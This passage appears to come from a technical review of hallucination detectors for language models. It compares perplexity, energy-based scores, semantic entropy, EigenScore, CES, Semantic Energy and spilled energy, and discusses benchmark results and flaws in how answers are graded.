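Two later papers also use perplexity and energy as baselines. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) keeps the same grading rules but uses newer models and replaces CoQA with RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts the models to reason step by step and grades only whether the final answer matches exactly. Its datasets cover school mathematics (GSM8K, and MGSM in French and Japanese), questions that apply scientific theorems (TheoremQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and questions about short passages (Belebele). Two of its models are "distilled", meaning DeepSeek trained them to imitate its reasoning model R1.

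The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the models listed. For the question sets that Chen and Chatterjee used, the figures rely on the cosine-similarity rule.

| Models | Questions | Perplexity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 13B, OPT 6.7B | CoQA | 0.609–0.641 | 0.456–0.517 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B, OPT 6.7B | SQuAD | 0.575–0.591 | 0.360–0.451 |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B, OPT 6.7B | Natural Questions | 0.735–0.764 | 0.591–0.643 |
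| LLaMA 7B and 13B, OPT 6.7B | TriviaQA | 0.826–0.847 | 0.668–0.713 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3 8B (base and Instruct) | RACE | 0.508–0.602 | 0.501–0.559 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3 8B (base and Instruct) | SQuAD | 0.451–0.525 | 0.353–0.431 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3 8B (base and Instruct) | Natural Questions | 0.482–0.575 | 0.259–0.337 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Llama 3 8B (base and Instruct) | TriviaQA | 0.382–0.617 | 0.274–0.425 |
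| Gemma 2 9B (base and Instruct) | RACE | 0.599–0.602 | 0.441–0.573 |
| Gemma 2 9B (base and Instruct) | SQuAD | 0.474–0.532 | 0.521–0.801 |
| Gemma 2 9B (base and Instruct) | Natural Questions | 0.299–0.315 | 0.649–0.772 |
| Gemma 2 9B (base and Instruct) | TriviaQA | 0.321–0.431 | 0.689–0.923 |
| Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 7B, two distilled models | GSM8K | 0.579–0.693 | 0.539–0.737 |
| Llama 2 7B, Qwen1.5 7B, two distilled models | TheoremQA | 0.506–0.688 | 0.418–0.673 |
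| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, distilled Llama 8B | MMLU | 0.468–0.884 | 0.523–0.917 |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, distilled Llama 8B | Belebele | 0.444–0.924 | 0.395–0.943 |
| Llama 2 7B, distilled Llama 8B | MGSM | 0.481–0.590 | 0.472–0.591 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, energy did worse than perplexity in all 12 combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in five of the six that supplied a passage. These results are discouraging for detecting hallucinations with OOD methods, at least for this score and these models.

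Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its short answers. Most have only one or two words, so averaging over tokens loses little information. But Chatterjee and colleagues got much lower AUROCs for perplexity on the same questions, and some were well below chance. One of their examples suggests a reason. Asked who was the target of the failed "Bomb Plot" of 1944, Llama 3 8B answered Adolf Hitler and then repeated the question. Repeated text is easy to predict, so perplexity may depend more on what follows the answer than on the answer itself. For example, if a two-token answer has a probability of 0.4 per token, its perplexity is 2.5, but adding 20 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.98 each lowers it to 1.11.

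The results for Gemma 2 reverse the usual order. Energy had an AUROC of 0.923 on TriviaQA with Gemma 2 9B Instruct and 0.394 with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Gemma 2 limits the size of its logits, which might contribute to the difference, but Chatterjee and colleagues did not test this. The 0.923 should also be treated with caution. They report a Pearson correlation of −0.13 for the same scores, and a score that separates right from wrong answers so well should normally have a clearly positive correlation. A few extreme scores could explain the mismatch.

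Neither energy nor perplexity was consistently better in Ding and colleagues' results. Energy had the higher AUROC in 11 of 20 comparisons, counting French and Japanese separately. Its largest leads were with Llama 3.1 8B, where energy scored 0.700 and perplexity 0.539 on MMLU, and energy scored 0.779 and perplexity 0.593 on Belebele. With the distilled Qwen model, perplexity was better on both GSM8K and TheoremQA.

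Asking a model to reason step by step makes the average harder to interpret, because it covers the whole explanation while the grade depends only on the final answer. In one GSM8K example, a farmer gives each of 20 chickens three cups of feed a day, divided into three meals. The model multiplies three cups by three meals to get nine cups per chicken, then does the remaining steps correctly and answers 140 instead of 20. Those later steps follow from the mistake, so the model may still assign them high probability.

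Some of the high results may also reflect unfinished reasoning. The distilled Llama model had AUROCs of about 0.9 on MMLU and Belebele with both scores, far above its results on mathematics. Ding and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. A score that separates incomplete or rambling text from other text would do well on such cases without detecting false statements. They do not report how many responses reached the limit.

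### Three versions of the energy baseline

The energy columns do not all measure the same quantity. Chen and colleagues averaged the energy over the tokens of the answer, while Chatterjee and colleagues define it from the logits given the input alone. As written, the latter formula gives the energy just before the model produces its first token, so a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question would get the same score. This score can therefore only identify questions that tend to lead to mistakes.

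Ding and colleagues average over the steps of the output, as Chen and colleagues do, but set the temperature $\tau$ to 0.7. A lower temperature gives more weight to the largest logit, which can change the ranking. For the logits 5, 5 and 5, the energy is −6.10 at temperature 1 and −5.77 at 0.7. For the logits 5.9, 0 and 0, it is −5.91 at temperature 1 and −5.90 at 0.7. The first set therefore looks safer than the second at temperature 1 but more suspect at 0.7.

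The 0.70 that energy achieved with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU can't be compared directly with its average of 0.42 with Llama 3 8B Instruct in Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, because the formula, questions, prompts and grading all changed along with the model. Even within the HIDE results, perplexity is a score for the whole answer, while energy is a score for the question. None of these figures applies to Semantic Energy or spilled energy, which use other formulas.

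The perplexity baselines are easier to compare because all three papers use the average negative log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. Ding and colleagues use the highest token probability at each step instead of the probability of the token produced, but they used greedy decoding, so the two are equal.

### Comparing several answers to the same question

Other detectors ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the sampled answers by meaning. A second language model typically decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The score is the entropy over the groups:

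$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, and the group probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The discrete version uses the share of sampled answers in each group as its probability.

Suppose a model gives five answers when asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups: "Montreal Canadiens", "the Canadiens", "Montreal", "Detroit Red Wings" and "Toronto Maple Leafs". The first three name the same team, so the three teams' shares of the answers are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the discrete semantic entropy is 0.95. Counting each wording as a different answer would give 1.61. If all five answers named the Canadiens, the semantic entropy would be zero however the model worded them.

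EigenScore, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, compares hidden states instead of words. The program samples $K$ answers and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from a middle layer of the model. It then computes a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \lambda_i$$

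The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ after adding 0.001 to its diagonal. When the answers have nearly the same hidden states, one eigenvalue is large and the rest stay near 0.001, so the score is low. When the answers differ, more eigenvalues are large and the score rises.

EigenScore, computed from ten sampled answers per question, reached AUROCs of 0.815 to 0.838 on SQuAD, where perplexity reached at most 0.591. On TriviaQA, EigenScore reached 0.803 to 0.830, slightly below perplexity for every model.

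Sampling cannot detect the error in one of Chen and colleagues' examples. LLaMA 7B wrongly answered a question about the Stanley Cup with the Detroit Red Wings every time. The EigenScore was −2.63 (using base-10 logarithms), the same as for a question about the Holy Roman Empire that the model answered correctly every time. The average negative log-probabilities were also close, at 0.366 for the wrong answer and 0.361 for the right one. Semantic entropy would be zero in both cases.

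To reduce this kind of overconfidence, Chen and colleagues borrowed a technique from OOD detection that limits extreme values in the hidden states. It raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests. This small gain came from adapting an OOD technique, not from using an OOD score directly.

The cost of these methods depends mainly on how many answers the model has to generate.

| Method | Generations per question | What else it needs |
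|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | Log-probabilities of the tokens produced |
| Energy score | 1 | Raw logits or log-partition values |
| HIDE | 1 | Hidden states |
| Semantic entropy | Usually 5 to 10 | A way to compare meanings |
| EigenScore | 5 or 10 in these tests | Hidden states |

Chatterjee and colleagues' method, HIDE, measures how strongly the hidden states of important words in the output depend on those in the input, and treats weak dependence as a sign of hallucination. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, it took about 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 3.4 for EigenScore with five answers. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.74 across the six models. But it gives every one-token answer a score of zero, so it cannot distinguish a correct "Greece" from a wrong one. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using perplexity for such answers.

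### Looking at the most uncertain token as well

If single-pass scores fail because averaging hides the doubtful token, a score that also looks at that token should do better. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose such a score, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). It first collects the token entropies from a sample of the model's answers and records $\hat{F}_0(h)$, the share of tokens whose entropy is at most $h$. For a new answer with mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, the score is

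$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h}) \cdot \hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose 70% of the tokens in the sample have an entropy of at most 0.2, 80% at most 0.4 and 99% at most 2.5. An answer with a mean of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.4 has a CES of 0.75. A second answer has the same mean, so mean entropy alone could not separate the two, but its maximum of 2.5 gives it a CES of 0.83, which makes it more suspect.

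In the supervised version, the sample contains only answers that a grader marked correct. The unsupervised version uses all the answers and assumes that wrong ones are fairly rare. Both versions need one generation per question and can work with the partial lists of token probabilities that some commercial APIs return.

Villani and colleagues compared CES with 16 other methods on ten models and eight question sets, giving 80 combinations with 500 answers each. They ranked the methods by AUROC in each combination. The unsupervised version of CES had an average rank of 6.29, while the best method had 6.16. Average ranks had to differ by about 2.8 to be significantly different, so CES did not differ significantly from the leading multi-sample methods. It beat semantic entropy in 72% of the combinations.

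Plain perplexity was also competitive, as the averages over the eight question sets show for two of the models. Kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy, but it accounts for how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups.

| Method | Generations | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| CES, unsupervised | 1 | 0.665 | 0.678 |
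| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |
| EigenScore | Several | 0.653 | 0.606 |

Adding the maximum improves the score by about 0.005, much less than the standard errors of the individual results, which are roughly 0.02 to 0.06. This weakens the case for CES over perplexity. However, perplexity matched or beat semantic entropy on average in these tests with only one generation, which weakens the view that single-pass scores are too crude to be useful. The EigenScore figure for GPT-4o mini is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give users the hidden states that the original method requires.

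Villani and colleagues computed the reference distribution and the AUROC from the same 500 answers. This probably matters little for the unsupervised version, which uses no labels and only converts entropies into percentiles. A larger problem is that some combinations had very few wrong answers, only 20 at the lowest hallucination rate of 4%.

They also argue that the shape of the entropy distribution contains information beyond its mean. Right and wrong answers had significantly different distributions in 72 of the 80 combinations, and in all 80 after the researchers subtracted the means. But subtraction can itself create a difference if both groups contain many tokens with entropy near zero, because subtracting a larger mean from one group moves its near-zero tokens away from the other group's. The difference before subtraction was also small. In the median combination, the share of tokens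 below any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points between right and wrong answers.

Maximum entropy tends to rise with answer length, but CES beat answer length as a detector in 85% of combinations, so it measures more than length. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses power on answers shorter than ten tokens and cannot detect a hallucination that the model produces with high probability.

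### How grading changes the results

An AUROC is only as reliable as its labels, and labels based on word overlap can be wrong. For a question in Natural Questions about where the body best absorbs iron, the reference answer is "in the duodenum". LLaMA 7B answered "in the small intestine", which is less precise but not wrong, since the duodenum is part of the small intestine. The two answers share only the words "in the", which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.57. Another sampled answer, "in the liver", is wrong but scores 0.67, because it shares the same two words and is shorter. A threshold of 0.5 would label both answers correct.

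The rule also rejects correct answers. When the question is whom the United States won its independence from and the reference is "the British Empire", the answer "Britain" has a ROUGE-L of zero. If the reference has two words, an answer of six or more words cannot score above 0.5, even if it contains both of them. Llama 3 8B's reply to the "Bomb Plot" question, "The target of the failed 'Bomb Plot' of 1944 was Adolf Hitler", scores 0.29, not counting the text after it, where the model starts to repeat the question.

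This bias can make a detector look better or worse for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are true. If a grading rule marks most long answers as wrong, any score that rises with length will look like a good hallucination detector, while one that falls with length, as perplexity does when a model repeats itself, will look worse than chance. This could explain some of perplexity's poor results in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments, although they do not report how length affected their labels.

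Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Progress* that ROUGE disagrees with human judgments. A summary of their paper from DAIR.AI's academy, *Illusion of Progress*, reports that a language model acting as judge agreed with people much better. With Mistral's model on Natural Questions, replacing ROUGE with such a judge lowered perplexity's AUROC by up to 45.9% and EigenScore's by up to 30.4%. Simple rules based only on answer length rivaled sophisticated detectors.

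Better grading also changes which detector looks best. According to the same summary, AUROCs under ROUGE and under the judge correlated at only 0.55. Using LLaMA 7B on CoQA, Chen and colleagues found a large advantage for EigenScore over perplexity, with AUROCs of 0.804 and 0.641. Villani and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, did not find this advantage with Llama 3 8B Instruct, where EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.675 and perplexity 0.686. The models and prompts also differed, so grading may account for only part of the change.

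Changing the threshold of an automatic rule has a smaller effect. When Chen and colleagues raised the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 on CoQA, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.652 to 0.681 and EigenScore's from 0.764 to 0.835. EigenScore stayed ahead, and its lead grew from 0.11 to 0.15. Comparing thresholds cannot reveal an error that they all share, such as the penalty for long answers.

A language model can also be a biased judge. Villani and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and tested it as one of their ten models, so it graded its own answers. It may mark a false claim as correct if it would make the same claim itself. Confident misconceptions would then be counted as correct answers, and because perplexity also fails to flag them, its measured performance would be too high.

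Other flaws come from how researchers assemble the test data. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a detector that measures only text similarity. It scored nearly perfectly on widely used benchmarks, so the labels could be predicted from the texts alone. When they compared 22 methods on 12 open models and six datasets under conditions that removed such clues, most of the established methods performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and DRIFT, two classifiers trained on labeled hidden states from the model's upper layers. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, so its result in particular needs independent confirmation.

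## Energy scores redesigned for hallucination detection

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, and the ordinary energy score averages over all the tokens in an answer, which hides a single doubtful name or number. Two newer methods still use raw logits. Semantic Energy pools the logits of several answers to the same question, while spilled energy compares neighboring steps within one answer.

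### How Semantic Energy works

The idea comes from image classifiers, which tend to give higher logits to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that low logits can likewise reveal a language model's lack of knowledge, even when it gives the same answer every time. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.
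3. For each answer, average the target-logit energy (the negative raw logit of the token produced) over all its tokens.
4. Add up these averages within each group and divide by $n$, the total number of samples.

For a group $C$ of answers with the same meaning, where answer $y$ has $T_y$ tokens, the score is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y \in C} \frac{1}{T_y} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \left(-z_{t,y_t}\right)$$

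Every answer in the group gets this score, and a higher score makes an answer more suspect. The last step divides by the number of samples rather than the size of the group, so the score depends on both how often the model gave an answer and how large its logits were. The table shows this for three questions with five sampled answers each.

| Largest group | Mean logit | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy with 10 subtracted from every logit |
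|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 answers | 20 | 0.50 | −16 | −8 |
| 5 of 5 answers | 17 | 0 | −17 | −7 |
| 5 of 5 answers | 12 | 0 | −12 | −2 |

Semantic entropy gives the same score to the two questions on which all five answers agree. Semantic Energy distinguishes them and ranks the one with the lower logits as the most suspect of the three questions.

In the last column, subtracting the same number from every logit swaps the order of the first two questions, because it raises the score by 10 for a group of five and by only 8 for a group of four. The subtraction changes no probabilities, and it would not change the ranking by the ordinary energy score. How strongly Semantic Energy rewards agreement therefore depends on the general level of a model's logits, which is a weakness. If the mean logits were negative, larger groups would look more suspect than smaller ones.

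### Answers that are wrong every time

Ma and colleagues tested the score on Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using TriviaQA and CSQA, which contains short factual questions in Chinese. The last two columns of the table cover only questions for which all sampled answers had the same meaning.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Semantic Energy where all answers agree, AUROC | Share of agreed answers that were wrong |
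|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 | 24.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 23.0% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 | 14.1% |

When Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to a CSQA question in every sample, that answer was wrong in 44.2% of cases. Semantic entropy, like any method that relies only on disagreement between samples, gives all these answers the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5.

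Semantic Energy improves on that, but not enough to make agreed answers safe. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct agreed answers, it still accepts 80.3% to 88.4% of the wrong ones. If Qwen3-8B gave 1,000 agreed answers on CSQA, 558 right and 442 wrong, the detector would accept about 530 of the right answers and 355 of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 40% would be wrong, compared with 44% without the detector.

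Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy. When the sampled answers to a question all agree in meaning, semantic entropy is constant, so almost any score that differs between questions and has some relation to accuracy would beat it. Perplexity varies from question to question, and Villani and colleagues list it among the usual baselines, along with answer length, kernel language entropy and asking the model whether its own answer is true.

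A more informative test would keep the grouping but replace each raw logit with the token's log-probability. If the results stayed the same, the improvement would come from using the model's confidence in its tokens, not from anything specific to energy. The test would be especially simple when all the samples agree and form one group, because Semantic Energy is then the average target-logit energy and the natural alternative is the average negative log-likelihood.

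Part of the improvement may also come from scoring answers instead of questions. Suppose four of five samples name one city and the fifth names another, all with a mean logit of 20. Semantic entropy gives the question a single score of 0.50, while Semantic Energy gives −16 to the majority answer and −4 to the other. Majority answers are more likely to be right, so the share of samples in each group might account for much of the improvement without any logits. Ma and colleagues found that scoring each answer by its own logits, without grouping, worked considerably worse, which suggests that agreement among samples matters a great deal.

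The semantic entropy baseline may also have been weak. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports an average AUROC of 0.826 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, higher than Ma and colleagues found for either semantic entropy or Semantic Energy. Semantic entropy can therefore perform much better on these questions than it did in their comparison, but because the models differ, this does not show that Semantic Energy is worse.

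### What raw logits add to log-probabilities

The target-logit energy and the negative log-likelihood differ only by the log-partition value, so they would rank individual answers identically if that value were the same at every step. Raw logits can therefore help only if the log-partition value varies with whether answers are correct.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless derive their score by assuming that a partition function is constant. They avoid a direct contradiction by distinguishing the sum over the model's vocabulary, which may vary, from the sum over every token that could come next in the real world, which they treat as constant "for simplicity". Nobody can compute the second sum, because a model has no logits for tokens outside its vocabulary, so the assumption cannot be tested directly.

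It also requires the logits to have a meaningful zero point, which ordinary training does not provide, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Ma and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the training loss is invariant to the scale of the logits and that logits resemble energies only because of how developers initialize and regularize the network. Strictly, changing the scale does affect the loss, because it changes the token probabilities. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0, for example, raises the probability of the first token from 0.67 to 0.87.

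Whether raw logits help appears to depend on the model. In the hypothesis-ranking test by Rajwal and colleagues, the log-likelihood and the target-logit energy did about equally well on average, but the log-likelihood was far more consistent across the seven models. It ranked the real hypothesis above a competing one in 69% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model, while the target-logit energy did so in 46% to 82%.

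Gemma 2, which had the lowest of these figures, limits the size of its logits, but that limit cannot explain every case in which raw logits did worse. Gemma 4 does not use the same limit, and its target-logit energy was right in 64% of pairs, compared with 73% for its log-likelihood. Ma and colleagues tested only two models, neither among these seven, so an operator cannot assume their improvement will carry over to another model.

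Semantic Energy also needs raw logits, so it requires access to a model's internals, as *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes in its work on models available only through an interface. *HalluField* (2025) tracks a different kind of energy as the temperature changes. The premise is that a correct answer has low energy and that raising the temperature replaces it with a wrong, high-energy one, so the energy should change a lot when the original answer is correct. This free energy is based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, so, like perplexity and unlike Semantic Energy, it would not change if a constant were added to all the logits.

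### Spilled energy and the chain rule

Spilled energy needs only one answer. Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, derive it from the chain rule of probability, which expresses the probability of each token as a ratio:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_{\leq t})}{p(y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{\leq t}$ is the text up to and including token $t$. In the product of two consecutive token probabilities, $p(y_{\leq t})$ cancels because it is the numerator at step $t$ and the denominator at step $t+1$.

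The softmax is also a ratio, with the chosen token's exponentiated logit above the sum of them all. Minut and colleagues match the two numerators and the two denominators. The chosen token's logit at one step and the log-partition value at the next should then both represent $p(y_{\leq t})$, and therefore be equal. Their difference is the spilled energy:

$$\Delta_t = z_{t,y_t} - A_{t+1}, \qquad A_t = \log \sum_{v \in V} e^{z_{t,v}}$$

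If a token has a logit of 10 and the next step has a log-partition value of 9.2, the gap is 0.8. In their conference slides, Minut and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that the model is internally inconsistent and therefore likely to be hallucinating.

But two equal ratios can have different numerators and denominators, as 2/4 and 3/6 do. Adding 3 to every logit at the next step raises that step's log-partition value to 12.2 and changes the gap from 0.8 to −2.2, but leaves every probability the same. Adding 0.8 instead would make the gap zero.

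Repeating the same adjustment at each later step would give a model that generates the same text with the same probabilities but has no spilled energy. In this model, the logit of each chosen token would equal the log-probability of the whole text so far, plus a constant. Ordinary training does not require logits to behave this way. The chain rule holds exactly for the model's probabilities whatever the spilled energy is, so nonzero spilled energy is not evidence of a contradiction.

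### Why the gap may still be informative

A token's logit is the sum of its log-probability and the log-partition value at that step. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + (A_t - A_{t+1})$$

Spilled energy is therefore the token's log-probability plus the fall in the log-partition value from one step to the next. In the example, suppose the log-partition value at the first step is 10.5. The token's log-probability is then −0.5, a probability of 0.61. The log-partition value falls by 1.3, so the spilled energy is −0.5 + 1.3 = 0.8.

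The first part is ordinary confidence, which is often lower where a model makes mistakes. The second part compares the logits before and after the model writes the token. This comparison could be useful if the logits tend to change differently after the model writes a wrong answer than after it writes a right one, but the chain rule gives no reason to expect this.

The formula also suggests an advantage over raw logits. If all the logits in one answer are 5 higher than in another, the target-logit energy and the ordinary energy score both change by 5, but the spilled energy stays the same because the shift cancels. Only shifts that differ between neighboring steps affect it. If a model's log-partition value were always zero, which the z-loss encourages, spilled energy would equal the token's log-probability.

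The most direct test would therefore compare spilled energy with the log-probability of the same tokens. Minut and colleagues instead compare it with the raw logit, the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true, and trained classifiers. They also test marginalized energy, the negative log-partition value at a single step. This is the original energy score, applied to the tokens of the answer rather than the whole output.

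### Results on nine benchmarks

Minut and colleagues first tested spilled energy on sums of 13-digit numbers. They made wrong answers by adding a random amount to the correct total, from 1 to 10 in the hardest version and from 1,000 to 10,000 in the easiest. Spilled energy separated right from wrong totals well and did better than raw logits, especially on the smallest errors. But the models had not produced these errors. A model may give low probability to an altered digit and high probability to its own mistake, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether spilled energy can detect a model's own hallucinations.

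The other tests use answers that the models generated to benchmarks covering trivia (TriviaQA), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA, with and without supporting text), films, mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande and Winobias). Minut and colleagues count every kind of error as a hallucination, including misclassifying the sentiment of a film review.

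The table gives the average AUROC over all nine. "Maximum" and "minimum" indicate which value the researchers kept when an answer had several tokens.

| Score | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B Instruct | Gemma 3 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.513 | 0.549 | 0.559 | 0.514 | – | – |
| Trained classifiers | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.621 | – | – |
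| Raw logit, maximum | 0.546 | 0.569 | 0.634 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.566 |
| Marginalized energy, maximum | 0.657 | 0.594 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Marginalized energy, minimum | 0.629 | 0.577 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.630 | 0.496 |
| Spilled energy, minimum | 0.732 | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.739 | 0.759 | 0.687 |

Spilled energy had the highest average for four of the six models, and marginalized energy for the other two, but results varied widely between tasks. Spilled energy was a useful detector of factual errors on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.785 to 0.918, but was close to guessing on Winogrande (0.482 to 0.551) and IMDB (0.432 to 0.598).

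Some MNLI results are almost perfect, including 0.9997 for the base version of Llama 3. Raw logits also reached 0.918 on that test, far above their average of 0.569. Right and wrong answers may differ there in form as well as content, for instance if the model sometimes fails to give one of the expected labels.

Minut and colleagues also report that instruction tuning made spilled energy more accurate and raw logits less accurate. Spilled energy did improve for both Llama 3 and Mistral, but raw logits got worse only for Llama 3, where their average fell from 0.569 to 0.546. For Mistral, it rose from 0.495 to 0.634.

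### When a trained classifier is better

In earlier work, Hadas Orgad and others trained the classifiers on a model's hidden states to recognize wrong answers. The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math* reports that spilled energy beat these classifiers across the nine benchmarks. This is true of the averages, which mostly come from classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another.

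A trained classifier is the better choice for a narrow service that has labeled examples of its task. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, classifiers tested on the dataset they were trained on had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.732 for spilled energy, and they did better on five of the nine datasets. On other datasets their average fell to 0.614, so spilled energy is the better choice when the questions are unpredictable.

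### Which direction is suspect

The results also depend on whether an answer's token scores are pooled by their minimum or their maximum. On IMDB, the AUROCs of marginalized energy under the two options add up to exactly 1 for every model. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they are 0.856 and 0.144. IMDB answers are probably single tokens such as "positive", whose minimum and maximum are the same number, so pooling alone would not change the AUROC. Reversing a score, however, changes its AUROC to 1 minus the original value. Evidently, one option treats high scores as suspect and the other treats low scores as suspect.

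Whether the maximum or the minimum works better depends on the task. With the same model, marginalized energy scored 0.856 on IMDB using the maximum and 0.976 on HotpotQA with supporting text using the minimum. With the choices reversed, both scores fell well below chance. As with perplexity on unfamiliar inputs, an operator who does not know what inputs to expect has no basis for choosing between them.

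Spilled energy does well overall with minimum pooling, but the comparison with raw logits is less fair than it seems because the main results report raw logits only with maximum pooling. An appendix reports minimum pooling for the base version of Llama 3, where it raises the average for raw logits from 0.569 to 0.726. Raw logits therefore score higher than spilled energy (0.687) on this model when given the same choice of pooling and direction.

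The definition of spilled energy also has inconsistent signs. Minut and colleagues define both energies as negative quantities, which would make the gap the log-partition value minus the logit, but their formula is the logit minus the log-partition value. Reversing the sign turns a minimum into a maximum, and for Llama 3 8B Instruct the maximum gave an average of only 0.501. Anyone who implements the method from the formula needs labeled examples to check whether high or low values are suspect, even though the method requires no training.

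### Finding the answer in the text

Minut and colleagues follow Orgad's work and compute their scores only on the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome". This keeps the other tokens from diluting the score, as they do when perplexity or the energy score is averaged over a whole output.

Locating the answer matters as much as the choice of score. It improved average AUROC by 24% for spilled energy and 9% for raw logits. Spilled energy averaged 0.733 with this step over the four Llama and Mistral models, so the average without it would be about 0.59 if the 24% is a relative increase, or about 0.49 if it means percentage points.

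Without localization, the score produces false alarms on punctuation and on words at the start of sentences, where many continuations are reasonable.

For tasks with a fixed set of labels, a program can find the answer by matching strings. For open questions, Minut and colleagues use a second language model, Mistral 7B Instruct, to copy the short answer out of the longer response. If the copied text does not appear in the response, or the second model finds no answer, they retry up to five times before excluding the case.

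With Mistral 7B Instruct as the model under test, extraction succeeded for 87% to 94% of responses, depending on the dataset, so the AUROCs leave out the other 6% to 13%. Some of the excluded responses may be rambling or evasive, and an operator would still have to decide whether to show them. The full method also takes more computation than a score from a single generation because it uses a second model.

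Finding the right tokens does not always solve the problem. Minut and colleagues' examples of failure include a question about the first person on the moon, with Neil Armstrong as the right answer and Buzz Aldrin as the wrong one, and a question about the square root of 64. They tentatively conclude that the score is more reliable on factual knowledge than on reasoning and numbers, although it did well on long sums.

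Spilled energy is also harder to apply to summaries and translations than to trivia questions, which have one short answer. A summary may contain a dozen names, dates and claims, any of which could be wrong. Scoring it would require a way to pick out every claim and a rule for deciding how many suspicious tokens make the whole summary suspect. Minut and colleagues tested only tasks with a single answer to extract.
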